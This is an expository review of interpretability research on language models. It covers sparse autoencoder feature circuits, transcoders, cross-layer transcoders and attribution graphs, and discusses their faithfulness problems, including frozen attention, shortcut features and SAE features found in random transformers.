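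However, the annotated circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the circuit that people can read does not explain most of the behaviour. This score is also hard to reconcile with the claim that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance. That claim is based on an average over four sentence types, and relative clauses may be harder than the others, though this is a guess.

A description of a circuit can include the right steps and still score only 0.21, because losses compound. If a circuit keeps 60 per cent of the signal at each of three successive steps, only about 22 per cent reaches the output. The nodes below the threshold might be weaker versions of the same detectors or unrelated heuristics, and nobody can tell which without annotating them.

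### Using the labels to change behaviour

Marks and colleagues also tested whether their descriptions of features could predict the effect of removing those features. They trained a simple classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. On a balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87 per cent of the time and the profession only 62 per cent of the time.

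The circuit for this classifier had 67 features. The researchers read through them and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, mostly because these responded to things like gendered pronouns and names. The classifier's answers then matched the profession 88.5 per cent of the time and gender 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Choosing 55 features using the correct labels worked no better overall. When the researchers ablated 55 neurons chosen the same way, the match with profession reached only 75.5 per cent.

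This is better evidence for the descriptions than the agreement circuit, because the researchers used the descriptions to choose an intervention that worked. But it is also an easier case, because the features needed only a rough label, "about gender" or "about the job", and nobody had to explain how they interacted. Raters gave the most important features in this task an average score of 81.5, well above the score for the agreement features.

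### Thousands of circuits without chosen examples

Researchers chose agreement and professions because they already had some idea of what to look for. Most next-token predictions don't belong to a behaviour that already has a name. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest a way to divide them up in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that prediction depends on many discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. On this view, a model has either learned a quantum or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them.

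The hypothesis would explain why a model's loss falls smoothly with size while individual abilities can appear suddenly. Suppose the kth quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant, and every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on those tokens. A model with the first n quanta then has a loss of

L(n) ≈ L(∞) + c · n^(−α),

where c is a constant. This is a smooth power law made of many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks with frequencies of this kind, and each subtask improved abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly.

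Real language models fit the idea less neatly. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one size, as it should if the prediction depends on a single quantum, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They take this to mean that most predictions use several quanta whose effects add up. If so, most predictions could not be assigned to a single quantum, even with a complete list of quanta.

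To find such skills automatically, they grouped predictions by the gradients they produce in the model's weights, assuming that similar gradients reflect similar computations. Marks and colleagues adapted this for Pythia-70M. They started with tokens that the model predicted correctly with a probability above 74 or 90 per cent, depending on the experiment. They excluded cases where the same pair of tokens had already appeared in the text, because the model can handle many of these by copying. They then clustered up to 100,000 predictions by gradients, activations or estimated effects, and built a circuit for each cluster using the method above with zero ablation, which produced thousands of circuits.

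One cluster contains sequences that count upwards. Its circuit includes attention features that increment many numbers and letters, and narrow features that recognize a repeated pattern such as "Chapter 3 … Chapter". These combine into a layer 5 feature that specifically turns "3" into "4". Another cluster contains predictions of the word "to". Its circuit has two mechanisms, one for phrases such as "They were excited to" and another for phrases with an object, such as "They asked us to".

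In both cases, a cluster that looked like one skill turned out to contain several mechanisms. The clustering may have merged quanta that are separate in the model, or the model may not have sharply separate quanta. The circuits show that features can reveal distinctions that are lost in the clusters.

Nobody has shown that these circuits cover much of what the model does. Marks and colleagues inspected examples and reported that the clusters were often informative, but they called the evaluation of clusters and circuits an open problem. They gave faithfulness scores for the agreement circuits but not for this collection. Michaud and colleagues found that tokens with almost no loss are by far the most common but contribute little to the average loss, most of which comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits. The filter for confident, correct predictions excludes these high-loss tokens,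 so we can't infer from the thousands of circuits whether the model's predictions on them split up in the same way.

### When the active features change

The edges in a feature circuit are linear estimates of how one feature affects another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compares such estimates with how the next layer actually changes when a feature is removed.

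Most of the tests used TopK SAEs, which give every feature a score and keep only the k highest. The public SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features. The standard linear estimate predicts how the scores will change but assumes that the same features stay active. Li removed one feature at a time in five public pairs of SAEs, each covering two neighbouring layers of a Pythia model. The set of active features in the next layer changed in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the features that had switched on or off accounted on average for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in feature activations.

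Suppose an SAE keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the second feature's activation drops from 3.0 to zero, and the third feature's activation jumps from zero to 2.9. The linear estimate predicts that the second feature's activation falls only to 2.8.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then picks the k highest again. For layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is an exact prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

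The size of the problem depends on the SAE and the intervention. Marks and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, whose features rise gradually from zero instead of jumping. On a public ReLU pair with similar training, the standard estimate had an error of only 0.075, so the problem should do little harm to the original agreement circuits. The error was also small, at 0.017, when a feature in the Pythia-70M TopK pair was weakened by a tenth. But when all 16 active features were removed at once, the margin graph had a slightly larger error than the standard estimate, 0.670 against 0.631. Combining integrated gradients with a fresh selection of features lowered the error to 0.124. Faithfulness tests ablate many features together, so they are closer to removing all 16 features than to removing one.

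### Why better feature predictions gave worse output predictions

Li then tested whether better predictions of the features gave better predictions of the model's behaviour, using sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. For each intervention on a layer 3 feature, Li wrote the predicted layer 4 features into the model and measured the difference between the logits of the correct and wrong verbs. The table compares the predicted change in that difference with the change the intervention caused.

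| What was written into layer 4 | Mean error in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard linear estimate | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new feature activations, old SAE error | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph and the exact feature activations both did worse than predicting no change, because Li kept the SAE error fixed at its value from before the intervention. In the example above, one feature loses 3.0 and another gains 2.9. If their directions are at right angles, the reconstruction moves by about 4.2, although the model's activation may have moved by only a few tenths. The SAE error must then move almost as far in the opposite direction, so keeping it fixed puts a large false change into the model.

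The effect was smaller in the real SAEs, but at the median, the features that switched on or off still changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's whole activation changed. Much of this switching therefore reflects the SAE's cutoff and has no counterpart in the model. Because the standard estimate ignores the switching, it describes the SAE less accurately but, in this test, describes the model more accurately. Li ran the output test on only one pair of SAEs and one task, so it's unclear how well the result generalizes.

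The same problem makes it hard to follow effects through several layers using features alone. Li predicted the effect of removing or weakening a feature two layers later. When the prediction passed through the middle layer's features and left out the change in that layer's SAE error, the median prediction error was 0.884 for the standard estimate and 0.999 for the margin graph, hardly better than predicting no change. A linear estimate that stayed in the residual stream until the last layer had an error of 0.053. The linear approximation was therefore accurate here, and nearly all the error came from translating the middle layer into features.

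Marks and colleagues largely avoid this when they estimate a single node's effect on the output, because their gradients pass through the full activation at every later layer. The risk is greater when researchers freeze the SAE errors at their values on the original input, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does when it builds feature circuits in the larger Gemma-2-2B. It uses a third type of SAE, JumpReLU, whose features also jump when they cross a threshold. The same cancellation could be missing there, although Li did not test JumpReLU SAEs.

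### The same model with a different SAE

If a circuit describes the model, it should not change much when the SAE is retrained. Li trained SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from six random seeds. For each seed, Li defined a graph as the full table of linear effects of layer 3 features on layer 4 features at one token position, then tried to rebuild one seed's graph from another seed's features. Only about 20 per cent of the features had a close match in the other SAE, so pairing features one to one recovered 22 per cent of the graph, measured by squared size. Writing each feature as a combination of up to 32 features from the other SAE recovered 57 per cent.

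Circuit diagrams normally show only active features. Li recovered 85 per cent of the first SAE's graph of active features using all of the second SAE's features, but 47 per cent using just its active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the activation cutoff recovered 73 per cent of that loss, while a random tenth recovered 11 per cent.

Judging by the 85 per cent figure, SAEs from different seeds seem to capture much of the same computation between the two layers. But they divide it among different features, so the cutoff hides a different part of it in each SAE. Two researchers who trained their own SAEs on Pythia-70M could draw quite different circuits for the same token, even though the model's computation was identical.

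## Can the computation that links features be written down?

Marks and colleagues measured the edges of their feature circuits with gradients, which describe the model only near the inputs they used. Explaining in general how one set of features produces the next requires describing what the MLP layer between them does. This is hard with SAE features because each one typically combines many neurons, each of which applies its own nonlinear function.

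Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use surnames to illustrate the problem. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP activates some feature after it. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether a Polish surname could appear without activating it. Averaging over many sentences gives a general tendency but not what happened in any one of them.

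### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the MLP layer itself. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec.

As in an SAE, each feature i has an activation zᵢ, an encoder direction eᵢ (a row of W_enc) and a decoder direction dᵢ (a column of W_dec). Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x).

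A transcoder's loss is almost the same as an SAE's, except that the target is the MLP's output instead of the transcoder's own input. The trained transcoder is a much wider MLP than the original, with only a few units active at a time.

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, it becomes easy to calculate how one feature affects another. An active feature i adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, and a feature j in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with eⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

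zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ).

The activation zᵢ varies with the text, while the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights. If the dot product were 0.4, for example, feature i would contribute 1.2 to feature j at an activation of 3.0 and 0.2 at an activation of 0.5. Whether j becomes active also depends on its other inputs and its threshold.

Features can also affect later tokens through an attention head. The head's copying map then transforms dᵢ before the dot product with eⱼ, and the head's attention weight multiplies the result. Dunefsky and colleagues take that weight from the model without explaining it.

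The fixed part can reveal what a feature does without reading text that activates it. For a feature in the first layer, one can take the dot product of its encoder direction with every token embedding. The highest-scoring tokens for one such feature in GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to work out what randomly chosen features in GPT-2 small respond to, without looking at the texts that activate them. One layer 8 feature received input from a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". A wrong account of the connections would probably have led to a wrong guess, so the correct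 guess is better evidence for the account than a circuit for a feature whose meaning the researchers already knew. They did only a few of these studies, though.

### The greater-than task

A model given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" should predict a two-digit number above 37. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small does this and found that the MLP in layer 10 was important. Dunefsky and colleagues later replaced that MLP with a transcoder. On one prompt, the most important paths ran from earlier features through head 1 of layer 9 to features in layer 10, which agrees with the original study.

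They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and looked at the layer 10 features whose activations varied most. The top three respond to years in particular ranges and raise the logits of the years that follow. The weights alone also showed a link between these features and two-digit numbers. Many of the strongest fixed connections to these features through the same attention head came from first-layer features for such numbers, which make up only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

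To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues kept the k features or neurons in layer 10 that varied most and set the others to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. But performance fell sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raises all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP.

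In this layer, the model seems to compare two numbers by combining a set of range rules. Each rule is easy to describe, but none makes the comparison by itself. The circuit is therefore somewhere between a chain of describable features and a collection of heuristics.

### How good are transcoder features?

A transcoder would be little help if its features were harder to understand than an SAE's. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. Sixteen of those SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder features. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders also raised the loss no more than SAEs with similar numbers of active features. However, Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate by testing transcoders, which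 may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference in interpretability. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map of the input to the output:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

A sparse transcoder has so few active features on any one input that it can only apply a simple linear map around that input. The skip term handles the part of the MLP's behaviour that is roughly linear everywhere. The table compares skip transcoders with SAEs on MLP outputs, with 32 active features each. The fuzzing score measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to identify whether the highlighted tokens in a text activate that feature.

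| Model | SAE fuzzing score | Skip transcoder fuzzing score | Loss increase with SAE | Loss increase with skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The case for transcoders without the skip term is weaker. On Pythia-160M they scored 85.4 per cent on fuzzing, nearly as high as skip transcoders, but raised the loss by 1.23 per cent, slightly more than the SAE did. With 64 active features, they raised it by 1.46 per cent, compared with 0.79 per cent for the SAE. More active features should have given a better result, so that training run may have gone badly.

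The skip term is a full matrix that nobody has divided into features, so part of what the MLP does has no label. An analyst can still follow an effect through it because it is linear. Paulo and colleagues left the skip term's role for later study.

### Cross-layer transcoders

If every layer has its own transcoder, similar features often turn up in one layer after another, and circuits become long. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by letting a feature write to many layers. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

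aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ.

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. The training loss adds up the squared errors over all layers and includes the penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢ‖ · aᵢ),

where Dᵢ joins all of a feature's decoder directions into one long vector. The tanh function levels off, so the penalty comes close to counting active features.

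Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The biggest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent.

Substituting the CLT's predictions for every MLP output gives a replacement model. This is a harder test than splicing in one SAE, because errors can build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model only on tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, and the two models had the same most likely next token in 50 per cent of cases. This figure excludes the easiest predictions, which the replacement model would probably match more often, and all of the original model's mistakes.

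The replacement model fails half the time, which makes it a poor guide to any particular prompt, so each prompt gets its own local replacement model. The local model adds the CLT's error back at every layer and position as a constant. It also freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation factors, which rescale the residual stream before each layer, at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the local model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

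### Attribution graphs

The only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model are the features' thresholds, which makes it possible to draw its computation as an attribution graph. The nodes are active features, token embeddings, errors and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

When the source s is a feature, a_s is its activation, and w is the sum over all linear paths from s to t, both directly through the residual stream and through attention heads. With attention frozen for a given prompt, the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the origin of any path that starts at one is unexplained.

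When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", its graph has three main paths, one each for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter, and these activate features that promote "DAG". The researchers grouped similar features by hand, so the three features that respond to "Digital" appear as one box in the diagram. "National" has little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect it matters mainly by affecting attention.

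Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of these weights, the total influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. This usually removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and 99.8 per cent of the edges.

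Two scores measure how much of a graph comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The graph completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that doesn't come directly from error nodes. It is different from the completeness of a circuit. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes along paths starting at tokens rather than at error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the unpruned graphs scored as follows.

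| Features used | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Although the completeness scores are almost equal, the CLT's replacement score is much higher. Shorter paths could explain most of that difference. If 80 per cent of each node's input comes from features or tokens, a two-step path avoids errors 64 per cent of the time (0.8²). If the share is 78 per cent, a four-step path avoids them 37 per cent of the time (0.78⁴). On an analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path was shorter with a CLT, at 2.3 steps rather than 3.7. So the CLT's advantage depends on whether the steps it leaves out were real steps in the model.

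Similar tools now exist outside Anthropic. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) released a library that builds these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, so these figures don't show that the *CLT-Forge* CLTs are better.

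Pruning lowers the scores, because removed nodes count as errors. In the graph for another acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default pruning setting), and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The diagrams that people read are simpler still, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them.

### Do interventions agree with the graphs?

A graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. In the acronym example, they set the features for "Digital" to the negative of their normal activations, and the features that promote "DA" weakened, as expected from the graph.

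Some of these results were nearly certain in advance, because the interventions also keep attention frozen, and the same weights that define an edge then nearly determine the direct effect of one feature on another. Effects further along the chain are a stronger test of the graph. If it shows A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A should also weaken C. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero to change the model's output, and they usually chose the layer where the intervention worked best, so their tests are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

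A broader test ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs rank these influences fairly well.

Predicting the full effect of an intervention was harder. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects on activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effect. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones, at least for predicting the effect of changing the first link.

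### Weights that hold for every prompt

Transcoders were meant to give connections between features that hold on every input, but an attribution graph describes only one prompt. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also have fixed weights between features. Ameisen and colleagues compute each weight by adding up the earlier feature's decoder directions over the layers it writes to before the later feature, then taking the dot product of that sum with the later feature's encoder direction.

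Many of these weights are interference. One feature promotes names of games, but several of its largest connections were to features with no clear relation to games. In a wider sample, a significant share of even the largest positive weights joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens, so these weights probably have no effect on ordinary text.

One remedy is to multiply each weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

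E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t] · V(s→t).

This made the game feature's connections much easier to understand. But the result now depends on data as well as weights, and it misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the formula sets their connection to zero. The weights were clearer when Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on two-digit addition. They found most of the connections hard to understand for text in general.

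### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved between tokens, but not why the head attended where it did. For example, small transformers can complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" using an induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token after it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attribution graph for this prompt shows that features for the first "Sally" promote a second one, but not how the model matched the two occurrences of "Aunt".

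The omission is worse when the reasoning happens in attention. When Haiku is asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces that answer to the earlier letter B but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that leaving out attention made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. Their interventions can't supply the missing explanation, because those interventions freeze the same attention patterns.

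Attention scores do have a form that suits features. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position t to position s is a product of the two residual streams, x_tᵀ W x_s, where W is a fixed matrix. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is approximately

Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(t) fⱼ(s) · (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ),

plus terms that involve errors and biases. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers attention. The difficulty is the number of pairs. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens.

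*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a few low-dimensional parts of the space in which an attention head compares tokens. The head gives a pair of tokens a high score when their features line up in one of these parts.

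Others replace the attention layer with sparse units, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) did this in a two-layer model that also had transcoders for its MLPs, and recovered the induction circuit. The model was too limited to show much else. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use both kinds of replacement. In an update on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers describe a multitoken transcoder in which each feature uses its own mixture of the existing heads' attention patterns. This could reveal a feature's attention behaviour when that behaviour is spread over several heads, but it doesn't by itself explain how the patterns arose, because it takes them from the model.

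Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continued training GPT-2 to make its attention sparse. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one to account for 90 per cent of the attribution between features. That makes the graphs much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may not work the same way.

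These methods narrow the gap, but they are not yet a standard part of circuit tracing. CLT-Forge still froze attention in 2026, and Draye and colleagues listed attention attribution as an important next step.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Even if attention were explained and there were no reconstruction error, a transcoder could still compute the MLP's output differently from the MLP itself, in which case its features would misdescribe the model's computation. An SAE only describes an activation, so poorly chosen features make it less useful but not wrong about how the model computes.

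Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a case in which the right answer is known. The original model is one layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate independently:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

In the training data, each coordinate is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns the correct features, one for the positive values of each coordinate and one for the negative values.

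Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5 per cent of the data. The original model did not change. But the transcoder gained a feature that recognises p as a whole and writes the answer for it:

y = p · ReLU(λ p · x − b).

The sparsity penalty favors the new solution because it needs only one active feature to handle p, while the correct solution needs three. Olah found that the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty determined whether such features formed.

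An example with invented values, λ = 1 and b = 2, shows how the mechanisms differ if no other feature is active near p. At p, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three coordinates. If the first input coordinate drops to 0.9, the original model returns 0.9, 1 and 1. The transcoder's activation falls to 0.9, so it returns 0.9 in all three. Its second and third outputs therefore depend on the first input, which they don't in the original model.

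The Jacobian, or table of derivatives, exposes the mistake. At p, the first three rows and columns should be

1 0 0
0 1 0
0 0 1

but the memorising feature makes all nine entries 1. Olah therefore added a penalty for any difference between the two Jacobians, which removed the memorising feature but left some of the others slightly off.

Olah warned against treating Jacobian matching as a general solution. In a model with superposition, the Jacobian includes small effects that come only from overlapping directions, and a transcoder shouldn't copy those. A transcoder can also match the Jacobian by learning features with large weights that are barely active. Olah described all his results as very preliminary, but the example shows that a transcoder can be sparse, accurate on its training data and wrong about the mechanism.

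### Rewriting two steps as one

A CLT has an extra way to go wrong, because its features can write directly to later layers and skip what happens in between. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this with a small model whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

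where XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

One of e and f equals 1 when a and b differ, and one of g and h equals 1 when c and d differ. The second layer combines these four values in a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which equals 1 only if both pairs differ. The model therefore takes two steps, and cutting the connection between them makes it fail.

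The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the features each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write the answers for both layers. The other four activate on inputs where one of the XORs is false. A circuit drawn from this CLT would show the inputs producing the final answer directly, without e, f, g and h. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the two-step circuit.

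One step is enough on these inputs. ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 when a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. Three similar expressions cover the remaining true cases.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it uses the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the concatenated vector has length √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features with vectors of length 1 have a total length of 2. For N layers, these lengths are √N and N. A TopK CLT has no such penalty, so a feature can write to another layer without being penalized.

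### How strong is the evidence in language models?

The researchers looked for the same bias in real models and called their evidence preliminary. In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Single-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers of active features across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's influence on the output came from its first two layers, while the influence of single-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth.

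The shortcut theory predicts these results, but a faithful CLT could also produce them. A CLT is meant to represent a feature once, in the layer where it first appears, even if the model keeps strengthening it for ten layers. Early layers would then have more active features and more influence even if the CLT skipped no steps. In the Gemma comparison, the CLT and the transcoders also came from different groups, so differences in training may have contributed.

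Gemma 2 2B has memorised that "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. In the single-layer transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs work alongside features for forms of "sell". The verb-list features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose graph makes the prediction look like pure memorisation.

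This is good evidence that the CLT missed something the model can use, but weaker evidence about the whole mechanism, since nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The researchers acknowledged that the CLT might be right about memorisation and that the intermediate steps might be artefacts of the other transcoders.

In an online discussion, one commenter argued that the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed one feature, and questioned whether the toy result matters if a single step can do the whole task. One of the researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that the training loss causes such omissions systematically. The team was working on more cases to support that claim.

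Another commenter cared about a wrong circuit only if it made wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. The one-step version above fails such a test. With a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the original model has e = 2 and outputs 1, but all four one-step expressions give 0. The researcher who replied thought the test was useful but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input.

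The most promising fix the researchers proposed was to penalise each layer's decoder direction separately, which would remove the √N discount. A commenter who had tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. If that informal result is right, the discount may not be the main reason for the imbalance in real models, and removing it may not be enough to restore the missing steps.

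## Are the learned features the model's own variables or products of the training method?

Olah's memorising transcoder learned a feature for a repeated input that the original model never treated as a unit. SAEs may do something similar with text. Text has its own sparse structure, which an SAE can find in the activations, so a feature can have a clear label without matching any of the model's variables.

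Most words and topics are absent from most passages, so features that detect them are sparse. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of a token's embedding is usually still there several layers later. An SAE with tens of thousands of features can therefore learn a direction for "serendipitous" in a layer that does nothing with the word. Anyone reading the texts that activate this feature would label it correctly, but the label would describe the input and not the model's computation.

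### Features in a transformer that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance
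- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model receives a fresh random vector at every token, so no token looks the same twice

They scored the descriptions of 100 features from each SAE with the same kind of fuzzing test that Paulo and colleagues used on transcoders. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. This fits the explanation from sparse text, because each token still has its own vector after the weights are randomised, but not in the control, which uses fresh noise.

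The scores separated trained from random models better in Pythia-70M, and Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference in one-layer models. The fuzzing test also does not detect that features in the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues first released the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title is narrower and fits the results better, since the experiment discredits the score more than it discredits the features of trained models.

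### Random directions inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and kept either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

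The table gives results for two SAE designs with about 160 active features. The editing score measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
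| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but the close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, in which training can still change the directions substantially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6v, where v is a unit vector at right angles to r. Training can choose any such v, so the direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

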